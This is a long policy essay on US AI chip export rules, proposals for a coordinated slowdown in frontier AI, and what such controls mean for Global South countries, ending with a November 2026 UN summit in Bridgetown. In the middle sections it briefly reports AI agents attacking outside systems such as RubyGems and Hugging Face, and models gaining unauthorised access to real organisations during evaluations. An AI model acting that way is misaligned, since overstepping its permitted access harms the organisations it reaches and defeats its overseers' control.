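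Each middle-tier country could receive chips totaling 790 million units of "total processing performance" between 2025 and 2027. An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the quota equaled about 50,000 H100s. Washington could double the quota for a government that gave it suitable security assurances. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 50,000 chips would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The quota would have let a country train a very large model by the standards of early 2025, but its hospitals, banks and universities would have had to share the same chips.

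Companies in the middle tier could get more chips by passing a security review. An approved company could install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. The bureau chose these figures to keep the clusters about twelve months, "or one generation", behind those needed for the most advanced models. Approved American cloud companies would have had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the partner group.

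The bureau justified the lag partly on safety grounds, saying it would allow time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the most advanced models and largest clusters spread. It also cited a commercial and strategic goal, preserving American technological leadership. Because the rule's drafters calculated how far behind everyone else should be, critics who object to a frozen hierarchy can fairly quote it.

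The quotas never took practical effect. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American partners. According to Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, with some confusion about which parts still applied. In guidance issued in May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that one older requirement had applied throughout. Exporters needed a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operated. Gupta and Reddie point out that the administration had meanwhile agreed, in December 2025, to let Nvidia sell some high-end chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

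### The rules in late 2026

On 19 November 2026 a new rule formally removed most of the old one, including the quotas. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to close a loophole that lets customers who cannot buy restricted chips rent them in third countries. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) mentions Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese companies rent such chips to train their models.

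Under the rule, suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the bureau regards these five countries as having an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The rule also restores older licence requirements for countries on several national security lists, which have long included Vietnam and Pakistan.

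For Kenya, Nigeria or India, the new system is looser than the quotas would have been, because the rule does not single them out as destinations. But it is tighter for some of the countries that had got furthest in hosting AI chips. Brazil, the only South American host in the Oxford count, now needs Washington's permission to import them. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for grouping Brazil with four Southeast Asian hubs without explaining why. It suggests that the most likely reason is a data centre that TikTok, founded by the Chinese company ByteDance, has been planning at the port of Pecém.

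The rule also exempts qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States. An American cloud provider can therefore bring chips into São Paulo by reporting the shipment, while a Brazilian competitor's supplier has to apply for a licence and wait. This may make sense if the only concern is diversion to China, because Washington can punish an American company more easily than a Brazilian one. But the exemption also gives Brazilian customers another reason to rent computing power from American companies.

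### "Enforced technological underdevelopment"

Gupta and Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, argued in January 2026 that governments have come to treat the computing power behind a model as a measure of its danger. In their view, security then depends on keeping computing power scarce, which for the Global South amounts to "enforced technological underdevelopment". Thresholds become a barrier to local developers, who end up depending on software and cloud services from the North. People in those countries, meanwhile, get little protection from surveillance systems and biased policing tools, which need far less computing power.

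Critics have fairly good evidence that compute is a poor measure of danger. Ukraine's army uses small models on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading Nvidia chip. Chinese companies trained DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models on chips that complied with American export rules.

There is much less evidence for underdevelopment. Gupta and Reddie name no developer in the Global South whom a threshold has stopped, and the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order required reports but did not ban anything. Their two arguments are also in tension, because denying someone the best chips holds them back less if clever engineers can build powerful systems on modest ones. The charge of underdevelopment fits the 2025 quotas better, and it fits the draft treaty's lower limits best.

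Defenders of controls can point first to exemptions for small buyers. Under the quota rule, a buyer in most countries could have imported the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. That many chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 17 days. They would cost more than $50 million at the prices Scher and colleagues give, so hardly any university would have reached the limit. But the exemption did not cover purchases through distributors, which is how many institutions in small markets buy their equipment. The exemption may also no longer exist. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule removed several exemptions, and mentions only one, for manufacturing, that survived. If the small-order exemption was also removed, a Brazilian university may now need an American licence for a single server.

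The better reply is that most countries could not afford enough chips to come close to the legal limits. A full quota of 50,000 H100s would have cost around $1.6 billion. The $3 billion global fund that Guterres proposed for all developing countries would buy about 96,000 chips, less than two countries' quotas. Training frontier systems costs even more, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* puts the cost of developing and deploying them in the billions of dollars.

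Electricity is also an obstacle. Fifty thousand H100s draw 35 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with servers and cooling. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* found that countries in sub-Saharan Africa average 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that a region short of electricity, water and network connections will struggle to run AI systems however good its programmers are.

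This reply works well for Malawi but much less well for Brazil, India or Malaysia, which can attract investors and supply the power. It also does not help with low limits, because 16 chips use only about as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens. A legal limit is harder to overcome than a shortage of money or electricity. A government can borrow money or build a power station, but neither would raise its quota, and lenders may hesitate to finance a data centre whose chips depend on a foreign licence.

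Open-weight models soften the effect of all these controls. The 2025 rule required no licence for them, and the draft treaty would let people keep using those already published, since Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could recall them. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* warns that governments that depend on foreign companies for AI may find their access restricted or revoked when politics changes. No supplier can revoke a model that a ministry has already downloaded, but the ministry still needs chips to run it and will get better open models only if someone else is willing and allowed to train them.

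### Why a fixed number catches more people each year

A threshold that only rich companies can reach today will come within reach of others as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the computation for a run of 10^26 FLOP will cost $9 million to $13 million to rent in ten years, less than a run at the EU's threshold costs now. If left unchanged, a limit that negotiators wrote with four or five companies in mind would by then apply to national laboratories and mid-sized firms in dozens of countries.

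Negotiators could raise the training compute threshold to exempt smaller developers, but better algorithms create pressure to lower it. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, then in four years a developer could match a model trained today on 10^24 FLOP with about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That run would cost $17,000 to $26,000 at today's prices, which an ordinary research group could afford.

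*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, would let an international agency lower its limit for this reason, or raise it if that became safe. The countries that host advanced chip factories would negotiate the agreement, and others would join later or lose access to high-end hardware. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. A government that signed because the limits looked too high to affect it would have no vote on either decision.

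Scher and colleagues hope to avoid repeated cuts to the thresholds by slowing algorithmic progress. Their treaty would restrict the design of more efficient AI chips and research that greatly reduces the computation needed to train general-purpose models. Members could not fund, publish or teach whatever the technical body prohibited outright. Steadier thresholds would spare small users from increasingly close monitoring. But a laboratory with few chips most needs to learn how to train models with less computation. Researchers in Accra or Dhaka could still train small models but might not be allowed to work out how to make them much better.

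## Would a coordinated slowdown freeze the hierarchy or narrow the gap?

Economists call it "kicking away the ladder" when rules stop latecomers from using the methods by which the leaders got ahead. In *Kicking Away the Ladder* (2002), the South Korean economist Ha-Joon Chang argued that today's rich countries built up their industries with tariffs and subsidies and now press poor countries to give up both. The phrase comes from the German economist Friedrich List, who in 1841 accused Britain of reaching the top through protection and then preaching free trade to other countries.

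Chang's evidence is historical. In 1820, when Britain already led the world in manufacturing, its tariffs on manufactured imports averaged around 50%. The Netherlands had no patent law between 1869 and 1912, so Dutch firms could legally copy foreign inventions. Britain also banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1842, a closer parallel to today's chip controls than any tariff. The American economic historian Douglas Irwin objected that Chang studied only countries that succeeded, and that others may have used the same policies and stayed poor.

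The argument applies to an AI slowdown only if the leaders got ahead by doing what the new rules forbid. This is true of large training runs, which American companies carried out without asking anyone's permission. The rules must also hold followers back more than leaders, and for long enough to matter. Building frontier models must also be a route to prosperity, as manufacturing was, because a country that can get rich by using other people's models loses much less if it cannot train its own.

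The analogy with Britain's move to free trade is weak in one respect. Britain gave up its tariffs once its factories no longer needed them, but AI companies still badly want to train larger models, and a real slowdown would stop them from doing so.

### Amodei's call and the answer from Beijing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, and Amodei believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take longer to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

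Other industry leaders responded within two days. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

Some observers distrusted a proposal from a leading AI company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has an obvious interest in rules that keep everyone where they are. However, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators before any rival had agreed to do so.

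The passages on China gave critics more material. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei's condition that any American slowdown be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian states, above all China. Amodei wrote that if American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects would pull ahead, take the risks the Americans were avoiding, and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies militarily. To protect the lead, he wanted the United States to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

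The distillation proposal is the part of the plan closest to what Chang calls kicking away the ladder. Dutch firms caught up partly by copying, and American AI companies trained their models on books and web pages, mostly without the authors' permission. Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a threat to national security. But distillation may copy a model's abilities without its safeguards, so the security concern has some basis.

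Beijing responded on 14 September through Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, who said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to The New Indian Express' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had written that global pacing would require cooperation with China. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser doubted that China would negotiate with people who called it a "grave danger".

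Chinese engineers were angrier than their government. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) describes a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for a tiny minority and leave everyone else with weak systems. He trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to prevent this, and says he works at DeepSeek because it gives away powerful models. The replies Zhang found online were overwhelmingly supportive. Liu's argument is about access to AI within and between societies, and many people in Nairobi or Dhaka could make it even if they don't care whether China overtakes the United States.

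President Trump did not want to slow down. The day after the essay appeared, he said that "whoever wins AI, wins". At a summit later that month, he and Xi Jinping made some progress on AI, including a hotline for reporting incidents. On 29 September, Trump and six American companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

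### The November proposals

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei turned from diplomacy to American law. He proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and evaluators inside each frontier company. He also wanted it to limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI and to let the government block dangerous training. He again rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

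Under the speed limit, a company that developed a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that wants a much longer slowdown. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

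In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that Amodei still favored pressure on China. Amodei argued that the United States was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China, and he asked Congress to pass three bills to do so. Lifland thinks this relies too much on the lead. He expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead will last, so he thinks only an agreement that also slows China would provide enough time.

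Leavy (2026) complains in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that a slowdown would help the follower, while many people outside the United States expect it to keep followers behind. Either could be right, depending on the agreement.

### Opinion in India

India has large ambitions in AI but no frontier developer, and Indian commentators disagreed about whether the slowdown was their concern. In *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (CNA, 2026), analysts said that India was not yet pushing the frontier, so its more immediate tasks were to spread AI more widely and manage the consequences. On this view, a country gains more from getting existing systems into clinics and small firms than from building higher-ranked models.

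*OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) reports that advisers were telling many companies to use cheaper, less capable models for the time being. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Das that he did not expect the proposed slowdown to happen. He said that competition would keep developers going and that China might carry on if the United States stopped.

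Others thought India should claim a role. The Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) declared in its subtitle that India "cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". *The door is open* (2026), in Hindustan Times, urged the government to set an example of inclusive AI governance for emerging economies. After the White House accord, experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) called for Indian rules on deepfakes and cyberattacks.

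In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the Delhi newspaper The Pioneer, Mithun MK (2026) connects the slowdown directly to the hierarchy. He takes the danger seriously, citing Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, which found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to real organisations, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems two months before the one on Hugging Face. He wants India to open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary pacing agreement with outside inspectors, agreed capability thresholds and a fixed review date.

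But Mithun MK adds the condition that India should insist on wider access, computing power for public purposes and systems in local languages, because otherwise a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". He also warns India against claiming leadership it has not exercised, since its government has never publicly argued that some technical progress should slow. Unlike the analysts who put adoption first, he treats the speed of frontier AI development as India's concern, but they agree that Indians need more access to AI than they have now.

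### A simple model of catching up

Whether an agreement freezes or narrows the gap depends on which countries it slows. Suppose a leading country advances one unit of capability a month, and a follower moves at the same speed but twelve units behind. If an agreement halts the leader for six months and leaves the follower alone, the gap falls to six units and stays there once the leader resumes.

If the agreement also halves the follower's speed, for example by restricting its chips, the follower advances only three units during the halt and the gap falls to nine. The gap stays at nine if the restriction ends with the halt. If the restriction continues, the gap grows by half a unit a month and passes twelve six months after the halt ends.

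| Months from the start | Leader halts for six months | Leader halts; follower slowed for the same six months | Leader halts; follower slowed permanently | No halt; follower slowed permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| 12 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 30 | 6 | 9 | 21 | 27 |

The case without a halt is the closest to what China has faced under the American chip controls. Compared with that case, even a halt combined with a permanent restriction leaves the follower six units closer to the leader. In this model, the restriction always widens the gap and the leader's halt always narrows it, so critics who blame the slowdown for a wider gap are blaming the wrong policy. That distinction may not reassure someone in Beijing who faces both policies together.

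Mild restrictions take much longer to widen the gap beyond its original twelve months. If the follower moves at a fraction *s* of its normal speed, the gap is 12 − 6*s* months when the halt ends and passes twelve again after another 6*s*/(1 − *s*) months. That takes six months at half speed and four and a half years at 90% of normal speed, long enough for negotiators to review the rule several times.

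If the agreement halts both countries, the gap stays at twelve. This is the simplest case of a frozen hierarchy, but the gap would also have stayed at twelve if neither had stopped. The follower loses from the halt only if it was catching up or had good reason to expect that it soon would be.

Under Amodei's condition, the leader may slow only by the amount of its lead. If the follower advances one unit a month, a twelve-unit lead allows a halt of twelve months, and halving the follower's speed extends that to twenty-four. The chip controls are therefore part of how the plan works, because slowing China gives American companies more time to be careful without falling behind. Chinese engineers who suspect that they are being asked to bear the burden of American caution have a point, though they would also benefit if that caution prevented a disaster.

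All this assumes that a halt stops progress. Suppose the leader stops releasing models but continues its research for six months. The follower sees the gap shrink from twelve months to six, while the true gap remains twelve. When the leader resumes releases, the visible gap returns to twelve months. It could be larger still if the unreleased models had sped up the leader's research. A government that had planned its budget or defences around the visible gap would have made a serious mistake.

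Lifland's estimates suggest that this problem matters in practice. In his model, delaying a pretraining run (the long first stage of training) by six weeks put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if the company's research continued. A fourteen-day wait before using new models for research, which Anthropic said it would try, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies kept to it throughout. Outsiders therefore learn little from the length of a pause unless they also know which work stopped. Evaluators inside the company could find out, but governments outside the United States would have to rely on what those evaluators were free to report.

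The model omits the fact that followers learn from leaders, by reading their papers and distilling their AI models. A halt at the front would therefore probably slow the follower too, especially as it drew close. The model also treats capability as a single quantity, which nobody has a way to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what China or the United States would be leading in, since one country could have the best AI model while the other had more AI at work in its factories and hospitals. He also warns that an overwhelming American lead could tempt Beijing to act while it thought it still could.

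The effect of a pause also depends on how far behind a country is. For a country three years behind the leader, and India may be further back than that, the same six-month halt would reduce the gap from 36 months to 30. Such a country gains little from the leader's pause and could lose a great deal from restrictions that outlast it, such as chip quotas like those the United States drafted in 2025.

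### Countries that use AI without building it

Rank in AI development matters very little to a country with no plans to train a frontier model. There is no useful way to measure how far Malawi is behind the United States, and a halt to AI development in California would not bring it closer. Malawi's government and firms care about what a model costs, whether they are allowed to use it, whether it works in Chichewa, and when better models will arrive.

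The computation needed to reproduce existing AI abilities could keep falling during a slowdown. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, a developer two years from now could reproduce today's best model with a ninth of the computation, even if nobody had built a better one. Limits on capability alone would leave this progress intact, but their draft treaty includes limits on efficiency research that would disrupt it.

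Users also depend on the companies that trail the leaders. Chinese companies sell models that are often cheaper than American ones, and they have released many of the best open-weight models. A restriction meant to slow China may therefore raise prices or delay better free models in countries it doesn't target. Companies that agree on pace may also compete less on price. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination among rivals are legally difficult and would need government support.

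HIV treatment shows that access to an invention can matter more than its date. Combination drugs transformed the illness in rich countries from 1996, but most African patients waited for them until well into the following decade. By then Indian manufacturers had cut the price from more than $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars. A cheap supply six years earlier would have saved far more lives in Lusaka than inventing the drugs six months earlier would have saved in New York.

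### The cost of waiting

A slowdown would still delay AI's benefits, and the countries with the most to gain would bear a large share of the loss. The World Bank devoted its World Development Report for 2026 to AI as a new opportunity for development. People's Daily covered the report under the headline *AI有望成为发展中国家的“追赶加速器”* (2026), or "AI could become a 'catch-up accelerator' for developing countries."

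Suppose, for illustration, that AI would eventually raise a country's annual output by 10%, and that half of this gain depends on models that do not exist yet. A slowdown that delayed those models by six months would cost the country a one-time loss of 2.5% of a year's output. In an economy of $120 billion, roughly the size of Kenya's, that is $3 billion, as much as Guterres wanted to raise for AI capacity in all developing countries. The other half of the gain would arrive on schedule if the agreement did not restrict existing models.

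The slowdown would pay for itself if it reduced expected losses by more than it cost. If an AI-driven attack would cost the same country a quarter of a year's output, the slowdown would have to lower the chance of such an attack by ten percentage points. For a disaster that cost a full year's output, two and a half points would be enough. Even that reduction will seem implausible to people who think catastrophe very unlikely, though modest to those who share Amodei's estimate of the danger. Output is also a poor measure of some losses. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and nobody can make up for such a delay afterwards.

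Some countries would gain from a delay for other reasons. India's technology services industry employs more than five million people, many of whom do the kind of white-collar work that Lifland expects AI to take over. A slowdown would postpone job losses there, along with the savings AI would bring the industry's customers.

The value of a slowdown to a country depends on what its government can do with the extra time. The November waiting period would give most countries between two and five months. A health ministry could use that time to repair the worst security holes in its hospital systems and have native speakers test the models its doctors already use, but it is too short to train a generation of engineers or build a power station. A slowdown of several years would allow both, but it would also delay the benefits of AI by years and give a temporary restriction on chips much longer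 to become permanent.

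## What is the case that coordination protects the most exposed states?

Supporters' main argument that coordination helps the Global South is that countries there will suffer from leading developers' mistakes and can do little to prevent them. This gives a health ministry that cannot repair its systems during a slowdown another reason to want those developers to be careful.

1. Harm from an AI model can reach countries far from where a company built it.
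2. A government with no frontier developer on its territory can regulate how people use AI at home, but it cannot make the developer test a model, fix it or hold it back.
3. Weak cyber defences, thin public budgets and reliance on foreign systems make the same incident more damaging there.
4. Such a country therefore gains more than others from rules that bind developers.

Ohemeng-Boamah (2026) made this argument in *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, published in a South African newspaper five days after Amodei's September essay. Most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use frontier models but don't produce them. Yet they may bear an outsized share of the fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses and automated decisions based on foreign data. Ohemeng-Boamah calls apocalyptic claims "unproven", so this version doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause human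 extinction.

National law has practical limits. A regulator in Accra can fine a Ghanaian bank for misusing a chatbot, or ban the chatbot. But it has no power to see the developer's internal safety tests, and a ban would not stop an AI agent on a foreign server from attacking the bank.

Suppose two countries each face a 10% chance of a serious AI-driven attack each year. One has a $1 trillion economy and good defences, and would lose 0.2% of a year's output in an attack. The other has a $10 billion economy and poor defences, and would lose 2%. If rules on developers halved the chance of an attack, the poorer country would save an expected 0.1% of its output each year and the richer one 0.01%. In dollars, though, the richer country would save $100 million and the poorer one only $10 million. The poorer, more exposed country gains more relative to its income, but the richer one has more money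 at stake, which gives it its own reason to pay for enforcement.

### Evidence on exposure

According to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. These teams contain cyberattacks and get systems running again. Gill took the figures from the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 (Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026)).

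The gap is smaller per country, about 24 to 1 instead of 83 to 1, because the World Bank counts nearly 90 high-income economies and only about 25 low-income ones. But six teams can cover at most six countries, so at least three-quarters of low-income countries have none.

Measures of general readiness for AI rank countries in a similar order. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, based on 2023 data, scores countries from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Advanced economies averaged about 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. The index mostly measures how well a country could benefit from AI, so it is only indirect evidence about defence. On safety itself, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26.8% of the states measured had taken any concrete action on the safety,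 accuracy or reliability of AI, which works out at 11 of 41. It identified no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa, although Kenya had helped to found the international network of such institutes.

A country's exposure depends on more than its income. The World Bank classes Barbados as a high-income country, but an island of about 280,000 people has few security specialists to hire. Costa Rica is much richer than most of the countries in this debate, yet in 2022, before capable AI agents existed, a criminal group's ransomware crippled its tax and customs systems. Its president declared a national emergency.

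Poor countries may be less exposed. Segun and colleagues accept that AI may be less widespread in Africa, and a clinic that keeps paper records can't lose them to a hacker. But many poor countries are moving payments and public services online faster than they can train people to defend them. They may also depend heavily on one system, as Kenya does on the mobile payment service M-Pesa, so a single failure can affect most of the population.

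### Which bystanders have leverage

Some Southern researchers doubt that their countries are as powerless as the argument assumes. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, start from the premise that highly capable AI could cause a global catastrophe. All three belong to the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi. They observed that the vast majority of work on preventing such a catastrophe dealt with the United States, China and Europe. For example, Open Philanthropy, which they describe as by far the field's leading funder, had recently advertised for policy specialists on the United States, the EU, Britain and China.

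Abungu and colleagues name India, Singapore and Brazil among the countries that could matter more than people assume, and give four reasons.

- Companies might train dangerous models in these countries, on local supercomputers or in rented data centres.
- Developers might go on relying on workers there for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer.
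- Local engineers could adapt a powerful open-weight model into a more dangerous one.
- Southern governments have often shaped how multilateral rules turned out. In disputes over intellectual property, for example, they argued that public health mattered more than patents.

In the first three cases, a government could reduce the risk with its own laws. The point about data centres has held up well, since by 2026 the US government was worried enough about chips in Malaysia and Brazil to require licences for them. Feedback work probably gives a government less power, because a company can move the work to another country or use an AI model to do the rating. The point about open-weight models is uncomfortable because it implies that a Southern country could be a source of the danger as well as a victim.

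Most countries with leverage are not among the most exposed. Singapore is among the richest countries in the world, and Abungu's next paper on the subject left it out of the Global South. Malawi has very little AI industry to regulate. A country like that can gain much influence only through multilateral rules, and only as part of a coalition.

### Six dangers for the Global South

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that the development of AI elsewhere should worry Southern governments. Their paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, is titled *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. It defines highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable mental work at least as well as people do. They expected such systems within five to ten years, and they link the likely effects to weaknesses that many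 Southern countries share.

The first two columns below broadly follow their paper. The last is a rough assessment of how much rules on frontier developers would help.

| Danger | What makes it worse in the Global South | Would rules on developers help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs and exports | Reliance on cheap labour and export industries | They might delay it |
| More destructive wars | Frequent armed conflict | Partly, by keeping some capabilities from armed groups |
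| Lasting authoritarian rule | Weak state institutions | Rarely, if the government is the customer |
| Mass manipulation | High trust in technology | Partly, through safeguards in models that companies host |
| Cultural subordination | Cultures with less global influence | Very little |
| Loss of control over AI | Nothing specific to the region | Yes, if states enforce them |

The economic danger gets the most detailed explanation. Many poor countries have developed by offering cheap labour to foreign companies. If AI does the same work for less, those companies can move the work back home. Office work such as IT services and telemarketing would probably go first, and factory work might follow as robots improve. Poor countries would then earn less from exports, while most of the productivity gains would go to countries with better infrastructure and more skilled workers. Common safety rules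 would not prevent any of this, because a safe model can still replace call centre workers in Manila.

Myanmar is the paper's example of how quickly a foreign technology can overwhelm a society. Less than 1% of the population had internet access in 2011, and roughly 44% had it by 2020. People gained information and new ways to earn a living, but some used the new platforms to spread hate speech, which worsened ethnic violence. Most of the companies running the platforms were foreign, so rules on producers might have helped. But the government may not have wanted such rules, since Myanmar's military used social media to stir up hatred against the Rohingya minority.

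The exposure argument applies least well to loss of control. If AI caused human extinction, people in Lusaka and London would both die, and the paper identifies no specifically Southern weakness that would make this outcome worse. Southern countries have less influence over that risk and may get fewer of the benefits that rich countries receive for taking it. This is a complaint about fairness, which could persuade even a government that did not consider itself unusually vulnerable.

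### An African list of risks

Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 mostly African researchers and practitioners, define AI safety broadly, covering both threats to elections and human extinction. The risks they list for Africa include deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video) in election campaigns, dependence on foreign firms that control data, a shortage of computing power, job disruption, and environmental harm made worse by climate change.

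Many of the examples Segun and colleagues give involve African governments as well as foreign companies. Activists in Zimbabwe fear the authorities will use facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo to watch opponents. In Uganda, the police say such cameras helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists worry about the government's human rights record. Segun and colleagues are equally wary of foreign suppliers. They mention Huawei's plan to invest $430 million in African data centres, and call the combined activities of American and Chinese firms "something of a digital land grab".

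Their plan has five parts:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

Most of this would build African capacity, and African governments could begin it without waiting for the United States and China to reach an agreement. A continental institute would also spare small countries the cost of creating their own. But it could test only the models that companies made available, so it would still depend on rules made outside Africa for access to unreleased systems.

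Abungu co-wrote all three papers, and Adan co-wrote two. The papers show that concern about catastrophic AI extends beyond California, but because their authors overlap, they are weak evidence of how widely African researchers share it.

### Bridgetown, 23 November 2026

The government of Barbados took up the argument in November, when it co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety with the UN in Bridgetown. The UN had expected about 150 participants, online and in person, but Xinhua reports that more than 250 took part, from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society.

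Barbados was a natural host for a summit about exposure to AI risks because it has no frontier developer and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, had already campaigned on a similar problem. Through her 2022 Bridgetown Initiative, she asked rich countries and international lenders to reform finance for states that face climate disasters they did little to cause. Mottley told the summit that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. She also linked safety with inclusion, arguing that a state cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI.

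Other Caribbean politicians had made similar demands. In September the Bahamian minister Sebastian Bastian called for small island states to join global work on AI and disaster resilience from the outset, and warned that access to AI would mean little without the ability to use and sustain it (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)). Not all local reaction was alarmed. In Barbados Today's *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026), the columnist Robert Chase answered "Maybe" to fears of a Terminator-like future. He took developers' warnings seriously, but was thinking about matters "closer to home".

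The summit came at a time of rising interest. Gill said 135 leaders had raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in September, compared with three in 2017. The autumn's two joint statements had also gained support. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Norwegian-Finnish Call for Control, up from 20 states at first, and 17 states had joined the Paris Call. Lulu Ranne, Finland's minister at the meeting, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

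António Guterres used the meeting to ask for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that could not implement these measures alone. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. That could help a country without a response team more than most, because it might learn of a flaw found elsewhere before anyone exploited it at home.

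Guterres wanted the framework within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. Gill said before the summit that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety systems. This is much weaker than the exposure argument requires, because a voluntary framework cannot make a company in San Francisco delay a model, though it can help officials in Barbados learn how to test one.

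The summit's main document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reports that participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mottley said participants wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The organisers had not planned to negotiate an agreement, and the call does not oblige anyone to invest.

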